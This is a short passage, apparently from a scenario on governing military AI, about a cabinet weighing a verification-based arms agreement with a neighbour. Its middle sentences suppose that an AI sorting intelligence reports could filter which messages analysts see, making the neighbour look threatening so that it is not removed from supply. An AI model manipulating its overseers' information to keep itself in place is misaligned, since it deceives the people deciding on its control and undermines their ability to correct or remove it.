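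An agreement with the neighbour to limit military AI could lower the risk of attack if each side could check the other's compliance. Otherwise the cabinet would have to judge the neighbour's intentions from intelligence reports. If the AI still sorted those reports, it could make the neighbour look more threatening by choosing which messages the analysts saw. The cabinet therefore has another reason to take intelligence back before deciding whether the country is safe enough to remove the AI from supply.
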